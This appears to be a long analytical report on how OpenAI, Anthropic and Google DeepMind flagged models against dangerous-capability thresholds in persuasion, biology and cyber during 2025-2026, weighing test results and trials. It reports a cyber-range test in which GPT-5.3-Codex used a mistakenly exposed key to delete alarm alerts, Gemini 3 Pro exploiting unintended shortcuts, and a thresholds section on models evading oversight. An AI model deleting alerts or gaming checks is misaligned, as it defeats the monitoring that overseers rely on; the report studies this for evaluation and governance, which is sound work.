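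*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025, Science) reports a far larger set of experiments, in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Larger models were more persuasive, but a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them added only about 1.6 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. An experiment the size of Google's would usually fail to detect a gain that small.

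Training a model specifically to persuade mattered more, increasing its effect by up to 51%, as did better instructions, which increased it by up to 27%. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than a point on average, so the large effect in the debate study looks less general. The most effective methods had models fill their answers with factual claims, and these models also made more false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an average shift of about 16 points when they combined the methods that worked best.

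A shift of that size from a single conversation is large for political persuasion, though far short of what it would take to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. People who agree to talk to a chatbot for a study also give it more attention than most voters would. But in the experiments, special training made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as GPT-4o. People outside AI companies can do this training, so a developer that tests only its newest and largest models could miss the most persuasive ones.

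### Whether persuasion was really ahead

Persuasion reached Medium first on OpenAI's scale mainly because the standard was low. A model had to match a typical opinion piece, which was likely to happen early because language models learn from human writing. To reach Medium in cyber, a model had to make a skilled attacker considerably faster. If OpenAI had defined Medium for cyber as the ability to write ordinary code or a convincing phishing email, GPT-4 would probably have met it in 2023.

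The results at the higher bars support this explanation. OpenAI never found a model at High for persuasion, and in November 2025 Google's best model was well below the alert threshold for manipulation but above the one for cyber. These results suggest that cyber was closer to severe harm than persuasion, and they are stronger evidence than the order of the Medium scores, which suggested the reverse. Persuasion may still be closer than it looks, because all of these experiments measured brief encounters. None tested what happens when someone talks to the same model every day for months and comes to trust it, although OpenAI had named emotional reliance as a feature of the real operations it detected.

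## May to August 2025: Anthropic and OpenAI raise safeguards for biology

Biology reached Medium on OpenAI's old scale after persuasion did, but it was the first domain in which a developer adopted the stronger safeguards. Anthropic adopted them as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, and OpenAI did the same eight weeks later with ChatGPT agent.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had partly made its decision before it tested the model. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold to be released under the older safeguards, but it had improved on some tests related to biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to put ASL-3 safeguards on its next frontier model even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted the safeguards working before it needed them, and it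 expected that getting them right would take some practice.

A model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic tested mainly for biological risks. It ran no chemical tests of its own, and a US government agency handled the nuclear and radiological tests.

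In the test closest to the threat, contractors in groups of eight to ten had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Biosecurity staff at Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. In the Claude 4 system card, Anthropic reported an average score of 25% for the internet-only group, 42% with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% with Claude Opus 4. The score with Opus 4 was 2.53 times that of the internet-only group, compared with 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and, in an earlier round, 1.53 times for Sonnet 3.7.

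Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic flagged the result because it was too close to the limit. That was reasonable with such small groups. Anthropic gives a margin of ±13 points for both averages. If this is the spread among participants, and each group had nine people, the true ratio could plausibly be between about 1.8 and 3.6.

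The trial also could not have produced a ratio of 5, because a perfect plan would have scored only four times the internet-only average. A low ratio could help show that a model was below Anthropic's upper threshold, but no result could have shown that a model was above it.

The other tests gave a mixed picture.

| Test | Line that Anthropic set | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 2.8 times or less is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant risk | 2.53 times |
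| Two long virology tasks, which the model does by itself | Under 50% rules out the threshold; over 80% points to it | 83% and 72%, given five attempts |
| Virology Capabilities Test | The experts' average of 22.1% | Above it, as Sonnet 3.7 already was |
| Questions about biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | Beat them on 17 |
| Evading DNA suppliers' screening | One workable design that passes several screening methods | None |
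| Four tests of laboratory knowledge | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

Deloitte's staff also questioned the model over three days. They thought it substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Some outside testers told Anthropic that the model performed "qualitatively differently" from any they had tested before.

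Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 at the same time, although it scored 55% and 64% on the two virology tasks, in the middle range where Anthropic's own rule called for further evaluation. In practice, Anthropic used judgement to place the boundary somewhere between the two models.

Anthropic's policy also required the stronger safeguards for models that the company had not yet shown to be far enough below the threshold, including Opus 4. In its announcement, Anthropic said that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed ASL-3, and that it might remove the protections if further testing cleared it. The classifiers that screened requests and answers covered only biological weapons at first. Anthropic meant them to stop long chains of assistance, not single facts that anyone can look up. The company also limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that stealing the model's weights would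 take longer and be easier to detect.

### OpenAI's warning and ChatGPT agent

Before OpenAI flagged a model as High, its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 18, 2025) described new safeguards and plans for a biodefence meeting in July. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some successors of o3, the company's leading reasoning model, to reach High, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk* (2025). He said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that the safeguards would need "near perfection", with people ready to act quickly on any harmful use that the automatic systems missed.

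OpenAI flagged ChatGPT agent, which can search the web, operate a browser and run code, on July 17. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) compares each biology test result with human experts' scores. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, the agent scored higher than any earlier OpenAI model but below the 42% median of 19 scientists with doctorates. On questions about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down, it beat 80% of the experts but did not beat their consensus answers. On SecureBio's virology questions, it did no better than earlier models.

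Eight members of SecureBio also tested a version that almost never refused. They found it about as good as o3 on most tasks, but better on those that required finding and combining many sources. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions of that sort, while o3 averaged 1.5. The testers thought this ability would be particularly useful to someone with bad intentions.

OpenAI then asked seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with the agent. They rated its success at about 7.7 out of 10 and thought it could compress days of research into minutes. They thought it would most help graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. A beginner would still need practical skills, and some of the agent's mistakes could cause even a semi-experienced person to lose months of work. But the experts warned that the real threat was a resourceful, persistent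 novice.

OpenAI wrote that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. But it argued that earlier models had already been on the cusp of High, that each new one was slightly better, and that a series of small steps could take a model over the threshold without any single step looking important. In cyber and AI research, by contrast, the agent did about as well as o3 and stayed below High.

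OpenAI used several layers of safeguards. It trained the agent to refuse help with weapons, and to answer only in general terms when the biology could be used for good or harm. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then checked whether each answer was safe to show. In testing, the classifier caught 96% of biology-related content, and the reasoning model caught 84% of the harmful material in a deliberately difficult test set. OpenAI also banned users who tried to misuse the agent.

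### GPT-5 and what "cannot rule out" meant

Three weeks later, on August 7, OpenAI also treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High, but for a different reason. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the model "remains on the cusp" and that OpenAI was applying the safeguards mainly to be ready for later updates. SecureBio found GPT-5 broadly similar to o3, which OpenAI had released in April without treating it as High. GPT-5 beat o3 by one percentage point on a new set of questions about errors in unpublished laboratory procedures, and o3 was still the best model on tacit knowledge.

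In practice, "cannot rule out" covered three different situations. Opus 4 scored close to Anthropic's thresholds, and testers had noticed a clear jump. ChatGPT agent was a small improvement over models that were already near OpenAI's threshold. OpenAI flagged GPT-5 as a precaution, although it had measured almost no improvement over a model it had not flagged. Neither company said how likely it was that a model had crossed the threshold.

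In each decision, the written tests were no longer useful for ruling out danger. Suppose a model able to guide a novice would pass a certain test 99% of the time. A model that fails is then very unlikely to be dangerous. But if harmless models also pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the odds of danger by only a tenth (0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1). By mid-2025 the leading models passed many of these tests, so the results could not rule out danger but were also little evidence of it.

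### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known test of this kind is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which developers share through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its questions describe a problem in a virology laboratory, often with an image, and ask what went wrong. In the harder version, the test-taker must select every correct statement and no incorrect one, so guessing rarely works. Human experts averaged about 22% on questions from their own specialities.

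In SecureBio's tests on this version, o3 scored 42.0% and GPT-5 scored 41.4%, close to twice the experts' average. METR (2026), in a post on lessons from the laboratory trial described below, reported that o3 outscored 94% of the virologists. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of unofficial notes on an Anthropic system card, gives a score of 57% for a later Claude model. Models had passed the experts well before anyone warned of the risk. OpenAI had used an easier version, on which people averaged 40%, and even GPT-4o, from 2024, scored above that.

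Language models can help novices get some of this knowledge. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people without expertise scored 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test with the internet alone and 27.7% when they also had language models, slightly above the experts' average. Across all the study's tests, which people did entirely on computers, models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. This gain is more than threefold, larger than the one that led Anthropic to flag Opus 4.

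### Novices in a real laboratory

Until 2026, almost nobody had tested whether this help carried over to physical work. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a small pilot the company ran in 2024, in which eight people attempted some basic procedures. Anthropic saw no benefit from Claude, but all the participants did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many experts believed.

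*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far. Active Site, a non-profit, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone in a laboratory near Boston for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and ran without their safety classifiers. They included o3 and Claude Opus 4 from the start, and GPT-5 from the day of its release.

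The tasks were harmless but modelled the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus that researchers commonly use. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

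Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference is well within what chance could produce (P = 0.759). People with models did better at growing cells (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), but the gap narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was significant (80% compared with 63%). The group with models also got further through the individual steps, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 that Hong and colleagues tracked.

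So few people finished that the main comparison has little statistical power. The team had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates it saw, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is consistent with a modest benefit or none, and makes a very large one unlikely.

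The result surprised the people who study this risk. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict it. The median prediction was that 12% would finish without models and 27% with them. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. After the respondents saw the results, their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

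### Why the written scores did not carry over

Each question in the Virology Capabilities Test comes from an expert who has already noticed a problem and described it in the right terms. A novice at the bench has to do this alone, and may not see that the cells look unhealthy, know which details to mention, or recognise a wrong answer. Virologists who score 22% on the test can still run experiments, so the test must leave out much of what makes them competent.

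Some of that competence is physical and visual. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because a video can show how a technique should look. Forty percent of the participants given access to models never uploaded an image to one. But poor use of the models probably explains only part of the result, since heavier users did not do significantly better at growing cells.

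The models also often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or materials for the assembly task, so the people who used them ordered materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones. An expert might have caught these errors. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, had GPT-5 propose changes to a similar procedure over several rounds of real experiments, and its changes made the procedure 79 times as efficient. The two findings are consistent because, in the second case, GPT-5 received the results of each round and did not depend on a beginner to judge its advice.

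Partial help is also hard to detect in a long procedure. If a novice has a 75% chance of getting each of ten steps right, they will finish about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056). If a model raises the chance to 95% on two of the steps, they will still finish only 9% of the time, and a trial would need many hundreds of people in each group to detect the change. This calculation is rough, because the real participants could retry as often as they liked, but it fits a trial in which people with models were ahead at nearly every step and no more likely to finish.

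### Whether the flags came too early or too late

Three weeks after Anthropic's decision, Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked whether developers' tests could show that a model would help an amateur build a weapon. There is a fair case that the two companies flagged their models too early. Opus 4 fell below the threshold Anthropic had set for its most realistic test, and every participant in that test made critical errors. The laboratory trial later found little benefit from the flagged models. Safeguard classifiers also sometimes block legitimate scientists.

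Anthropic answered that a virus attack could spread far beyond its first target, so even a small probability justified acting. The trial also came too late to guide the decision. It took four people more than a year to organise and cost $1.9 million, and developers released four new frontier models while it ran. METR argued that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because good classifiers take months to develop and improve with use. It also warned that trials may understate the danger if participants are still learning to use the models. I find these arguments convincing as a defence of the safeguards, but they don't show that the models had reached the threshold.

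The case that the flags were late rests on OpenAI's own scores. If GPT-5 was close enough to the threshold to need the safeguards, then so was o3, which scored about as well in April. OpenAI had also said its models were "on the cusp" as early as February. Other developers had even less basis for ruling the danger out. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies in July and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

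SecureBio confirmed that ChatGPT agent was better than o3 at finding and combining sources. This explains why OpenAI flagged it in July, but not why it flagged GPT-5 in August, since GPT-5 had no comparable advantage. OpenAI's better defense is the laboratory trial, in which o3 was available from the first day and novices still got little measurable help. OpenAI was probably late if the standard was to flag any model it could not rule out as dangerous, but there is no sign that it failed to flag a model that could already guide a typical novice through the work.

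Neither the trial nor the flags show how much these models could help people with more training. OpenAI's High threshold is about novices, but the company's seven experts expected graduate students and experienced researchers to benefit most. OpenAI also included help for experts as a separate danger when it designed its safeguards. METR wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts, though these are harder to recruit for and to score. OpenAI's wording has stayed cautious. When it released GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a later model that it tested on laboratory work, it said it was "treating" the model as High, as it had with GPT-5.5.

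## Google's alerts in cyber and biology, 2025 to 2026

Google DeepMind's models reached alert thresholds first in cyber and then in biology, during the months when Anthropic and OpenAI were adding safeguards for biology. OpenAI's first flag for biology came before its first for cyber.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 1, 2025) states that the cyber alert threshold "was originally reached by Gemini 2.5 Pro", the company's leading model that spring. The new model, Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, was the first to reach the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

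The date of the cyber alert is less certain than the order. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, Google's term for a system card. Fortune (2025) reported on April 9 that the card was still missing, a week after a spokesperson had called it "forthcoming". A card existed by May 9, the date on Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). The August card identifies the model that first reached the alert but not the day it did so.

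Google also used stronger wording for biology than for cyber. It stated that Deep Think had not reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL) in cyber, but wrote that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the CCL in biology. Google therefore flagged biology as a precaution, much as OpenAI had done with ChatGPT agent two weeks earlier, while in cyber it had only an alert.

The table covers the three domains for the next two leading models, with dates from Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. Google did not declare that any of these models had reached a CCL.

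| Model | Date | Cyber | Biology and other weapons | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Spring 2025 | Alert | Below alert | Below alert |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 1, 2025 | Alert | Alert, CCL not ruled out at first | Below alert |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 18, 2025 | Alert | Below a revised alert | Below alert |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 19, 2026 | Alert | Below alert | Below alert |

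### How far below a CCL an alert threshold has to be

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) calls the gap between an alert threshold and its CCL a "safety buffer". Its size depends on the speed of progress. If a test score can rise by at most *g* points a month, and *T* months pass between tests, the alert threshold has to be at least *g* × *T* points below the CCL. At 4 points a month with tests five months apart, that is 20 points. If progress speeds up to 6 points a month, Google has to lower the alert threshold by another 10 points or test about every three months. Its framework allows both, and Google did test more often after the cyber alert. The framework gives no figures for *g* or *T*.

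When experts judge whether a model has already reached the CCL, Google DeepMind also adds a safety margin to allow for weaknesses in its tests and threat scenarios.

### The cyber challenges

In 2025 a model would reach Google's cyber CCL if it could cut the cost of a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. Even a model that did six of an attack's seven equally costly stages for free would fall short, because it would cut the total cost only sevenfold. To estimate real savings, Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years and asked experts what each stage had cost and how much of it AI might automate.

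Its main test, the "key skills" benchmark, had 48 hacking challenges from an outside company. They covered reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. Google DeepMind reported these results for Deep Think:

| Difficulty | Level of skill | Challenges solved |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | College student | 6 of 8 |
| Medium | Graduate student | 17 of 28 |
| Hard | Experienced professional | 4 of 12 |

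A challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded in any attempt, and it had 50 attempts at each hard challenge. A model that succeeds in only 2% of attempts has a 64% chance of solving a challenge under this rule (1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64). The rule makes sense for a warning, since an attacker can also try many times, but the scores are a poor measure of reliability.

Google did not publish the score that triggers an alert. Deep Think was at the alert threshold with a third of the hard challenges solved, so the threshold in August cannot have required solving most of them. In November Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with six for the Gemini 2.5 models, and that this put it "over the alert threshold". Google had revised its framework in September, and the wording suggests that it may have raised the threshold too.

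Gemini 3 Pro had found an unintended shortcut on two of the 11 challenges. Google's experts read the records, concluded that the model could probably have succeeded without the shortcut, and counted both. Gemini 3 Pro also had better tools and more steps per attempt than the older models, so part of the improvement may have come from the test conditions.

Once 11 of the 12 challenges had been solved, the benchmark could measure little further progress. Google had expected this and commissioned 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks. In these, the model has to explore a network, exploit a flaw, find other machines and break into them. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13, which Google took as confirmation that the model was below the CCL.

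That conclusion is plausible, but 13 failures are limited evidence. If the challenges were a fair sample of realistic attacks, a model able to complete a fifth of such attacks would still fail all 13 about 5% of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). The CCL also concerns help to human attackers, who could take over wherever the model gets stuck. Google had said in August that an older set of puzzles, which tested attacks by the model alone, could not rule out that a model had reached the uplift CCL, because it might help people with stages the puzzles did not cover.

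Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro, and again judged its model to be at the cyber alert threshold but below the critical capability level (CCL). The company gave no scores this time, so outsiders could not see how close the model was to the CCL. By then Google's models had been at the alert threshold for at least six months.

### The biology alert and its withdrawal

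Google DeepMind named expert judgment and Deep Think's general ability as the main reasons for its biology alert. Eight experts from inside Google and seven from outside worked through attack scenarios with the model, then estimated how much it would raise the chance of success for an attacker with few resources. They thought it gave substantial help with some stages, compared with searching the web.

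Other results were less alarming. Deep Think's answers were more detailed than those of earlier models, but they did not consistently get a user past all the hardest steps. Outside testers also found mistakes that only an expert would notice. Google released the model with filters on dangerous answers, monitoring and the power to close abusive accounts. It also wrote a safety case, a structured argument that these measures made the risk acceptable.

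Less than four months later, Google withdrew the alert. Google DeepMind wrote in November that further analysis had shown Deep Think to be below the CCL, and that Gemini 3 Pro was below the alert threshold too. Gemini 3 Pro still beat Deep Think on questions about DNA cloning, and its score on the Virology Capabilities Test was not significantly different.

Google had revised the threshold in September. In August, the CCL covered models that could significantly help someone with few resources use scientific procedures, making them much more able to cause mass casualties. After the revision, the help had to result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google argued that this was a better measure of real-world harm, and it had some evidence that its knowledge tests overstated the danger. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro could save time for people with technical training, but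 helped others little and sometimes hindered them. Google also considered early results from a laboratory trial in which novices used language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google may well have been right to revise the threshold, but it reported a new model against a new threshold, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Gemini 3 Pro would have set off the old alert, or whether Deep Think would have set off the new one. Google kept its biology safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI, which faced similar doubts about its tests, continued to treat its leading models as High.

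Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly closer to the threshold than Gemini 3 Pro. Google had described the earlier model's information about weapons as "accurate and occasionally actionable". Google DeepMind described the newer model's information as "highly accurate and actionable", but found that it still did not provide new or sufficiently complete instructions for critical stages.

### No alert in AI research

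Google has two CCLs for AI research. A model reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. It reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past.

Google tested for these with five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of AI engineering problems that take a person several hours each. A score of 1 matches a solution written by a human expert. Deep Think averaged 0.96, Gemini 3 Pro 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.27. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time of a training program from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human solution.

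All three models scored below the alert threshold. Google did not publish the threshold, but it must be above 1.27. A model with a score this high can still be far from able to replace a research team, because each task has a clear goal and needs little background knowledge. Google can also use its own experience as evidence in this domain. It assumes that outsiders might try harder than its testers to get help with a weapon, but not to speed up AI research.

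### The tracked capability levels of April 2026

Google introduced the Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) in version 3.1 of its framework. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that this was the only version Google published without a press release.

In biology and the other weapons domains, a model reaches the TCL if it helps people with low or medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that cause significant but not severe harm. Before releasing such a model, Google has to put safeguards in place, assess the remaining risk and have a governance body approve it. If a model reaches a CCL, Google also has to write a safety case. The framework recommends a specific level of security for each CCL but not for the TCLs, and it defines alert thresholds only for CCLs.

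The other TCL covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to evade basic oversight and to work out how and where it is running. Its definition is almost word for word that of an earlier, exploratory CCL, which it replaces, so a model that would once have reached a CCL now reaches only a TCL. The requirements are more definite, however. Google had set no explicit rules for accepting risk under the old CCL, but it must now periodically assess the risk from models that reach the TCL, including when its own staff use them for sensitive work.

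These additions could affect the order of Google's future announcements. Cyber has no TCL, so a model could cross a formal threshold in biology first even if it were closer to severe harm in cyber.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google's next major model went first to selected cyber defenders. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, reported on October 1 that the defenders would get access through Google's Fairwind Program, and that the model had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide.

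Google's framework treats the size of a release as one factor in its risk, and lets the company add safeguards before a model reaches a CCL. The restricted launch therefore doesn't show that the model had reached the CCL, because it would also suit a model at the cyber alert threshold.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. This falls short of the acceleration CCL. For weapons, Google assessed Argon against both the CCL and the new TCL, but for cyber it used only the CCL.

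### Why Google's order differs from OpenAI's

Google's sequence reverses OpenAI's only if alerts count as flags. If domains are instead ordered by when the developer could no longer rule out that a model had reached a threshold for severe harm, Google's sequence also begins with biology, in August 2025. Only the cyber alert still applied in early 2026.

The two companies also reached different decisions about models of similar general ability. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber, while Google judged Gemini 3.1 Pro to be below its cyber CCL. In a comparison Google DeepMind published that month, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 54.2% of the problems on a difficult coding test and GPT-5.3-Codex solved 56.8%. On a test of command-line work, using the same supporting software, Gemini scored 68.5% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 64.7%.

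Coding scores are only a rough guide to hacking ability, and OpenAI's model did better on the command-line test when run with OpenAI's own software (77.3%). But the gap is so small that much of the difference probably came from the companies' thresholds and tests. Neither company's order can be taken as the order in which AI models in general became dangerous.

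## August 2025 to June 2026: cyber reaches OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic restricts a model

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it treated the model as High in biology but considered it far from High in cyber. By February 2026 it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers, as High in both. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, but in April the company kept a model from the public largely because it was so good at hacking.

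### OpenAI's three tests

OpenAI considers a model High in cyber if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from scaling up. A model could do this by running whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that matter in real attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that every severe incident the company had studied took three skills: finding advanced exploits (working attacks on software flaws), carrying an attack through from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. OpenAI chose one test for each skill.

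For the first, OpenAI uses professional-level capture-the-flag puzzles. The model gets a computer with common hacking tools and has to retrieve a hidden piece of text, for example by breaking into a program. As in its earlier tests, OpenAI counts a puzzle as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds.

CVE-Bench, a public benchmark, measures how consistently a model can exploit flaws in real web applications. The model works from outside, without the source code or a description of the flaw. OpenAI's experts regard these flaws as relatively straightforward. The score is the share of single attempts that succeed. An attacker whose tool often fails has to make more attempts, which costs more and is easier to notice.

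The third test uses cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model must carry out a whole attack, much as in Google's harder challenges. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. The networks have no active defenders and lack the clutter of a real network, which makes the right path easier to find.

OpenAI set a threshold for each of the three tests but did not publish the thresholds. If a model fell short on any test, OpenAI considered it below High. A model that passed all three might still be below High, but OpenAI could no longer rule out that it had reached that level.

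### From 27% to a High flag

| Model | Date | Capture-the-flag | CVE-Bench | Range scenarios passed | Treated as High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | 27% | Not given | None | No |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 18, 2025 | 76% | Below threshold | 9 of 11 | No |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 18, 2025 | Higher than 5.1 | 87% | 8 of 11 | No |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 5, 2026 | Same as 5.2 | 90% | 10 of 11 | Yes, as a precaution |

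The first two puzzle scores come from OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). OpenAI revised the puzzle set and removed trivial tasks after deep research scored 47%, so GPT-5's 27% six months later does not mean that it was worse than deep research. On the ranges, GPT-5 did no better than o3, according to passages of GPT-5's system card quoted by XBOW (2025), a cybersecurity company.

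OpenAI said much of the rise to 76% came from compaction, which lets a model keep working after it has filled its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. Hacking produces long logs, so a model without compaction tends to run out of space. Irregular, the outside security company, did not fully use compaction and found GPT-5.1-Codex-Max about as good as GPT-5 or slightly worse. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved nine of 17 medium challenges and none of the six hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 medium challenges and one hard one. OpenAI's result is probably the better guide to what an attacker could do, since OpenAI had trained the model to use compaction.

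OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High but asked for harder tests and faster work on safeguards. On December 10, OpenAI announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. It was particularly concerned that models could now work on their own for longer, which makes brute-force attacks more practical, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

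Eight days later, in its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI judged GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough. OpenAI argued that a model that keeps making mistakes, even occasional ones, cannot carry out large-scale attacks.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests. OpenAI called the High classification a precaution in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). The improvement in consistency was small, with the CVE-Bench score rising from 87% to 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the rise amounts to about three more successes in 102 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 percentage points, and the gap could easily be luck.

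The ranges gave stronger evidence of progress. OpenAI had added four harder scenarios, and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios, while GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight. In one of the new scenarios, the model had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy of the program, work out how it functioned and exploit the server. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them the exact memory addresses they needed.

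In another scenario, the model set off too many alarms and lost access to its target. It then found a key that OpenAI had left in a log by mistake, used it to enter the alarm system, deleted the alerts and finished the attack. After OpenAI fixed the mistake, the model tried similar tricks and failed, so the scenario counts as one of the three it did not pass.

Irregular's tests suggest an earlier date for the jump. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 72% of its attempts to find and exploit flaws, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 80% for the general-purpose GPT-5.2 Thinking. It also solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long, multi-stage attacks. The big rise came one model earlier, from 41% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November to 80% for GPT-5.2-Codex when Irregular first tested it in December, even though Irregular gave GPT-5.2-Codex only medium and hard challenges.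 Some of that rise probably came from better use of compaction. Still, OpenAI could reasonably have started treating its models as High in December, seven weeks earlier than it did.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex to the public with safeguards. It trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests and monitored automatically for dangerous use. Frequent users of the riskier functions had to verify their identity to keep access, and OpenAI could send suspicious requests to a weaker model. In March it extended these safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026).

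### Misuse before the first flag

In November 2025, the month OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below High, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which AI had done much of the work. Hackers had exploited weaknesses in Claude to attack around 30 organisations worldwide, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026). The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report discussed AI cyberattacks in largely hypothetical terms, while the 2026 edition covered real incidents, including semi-autonomous attacks by state-level actors, according to a newsletter post, *5 Takes on Mythos*.

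The campaign came to light nearly three months before any developer flagged a model as High in cyber. It does not show that Claude had already reached that level, because attackers can find a model useful even if it speeds up only part of an attack. But it was evidence of real misuse, which developers did not have when they flagged models in biology in 2025.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

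Anthropic's policy in early 2026 had thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by a model, and automated research. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on April 7, reports the cyber results in a separate section. A footnote says that the decision not to release the model generally "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". A list of formal threshold flags would therefore omit Anthropic's most restrictive release decision to that point.

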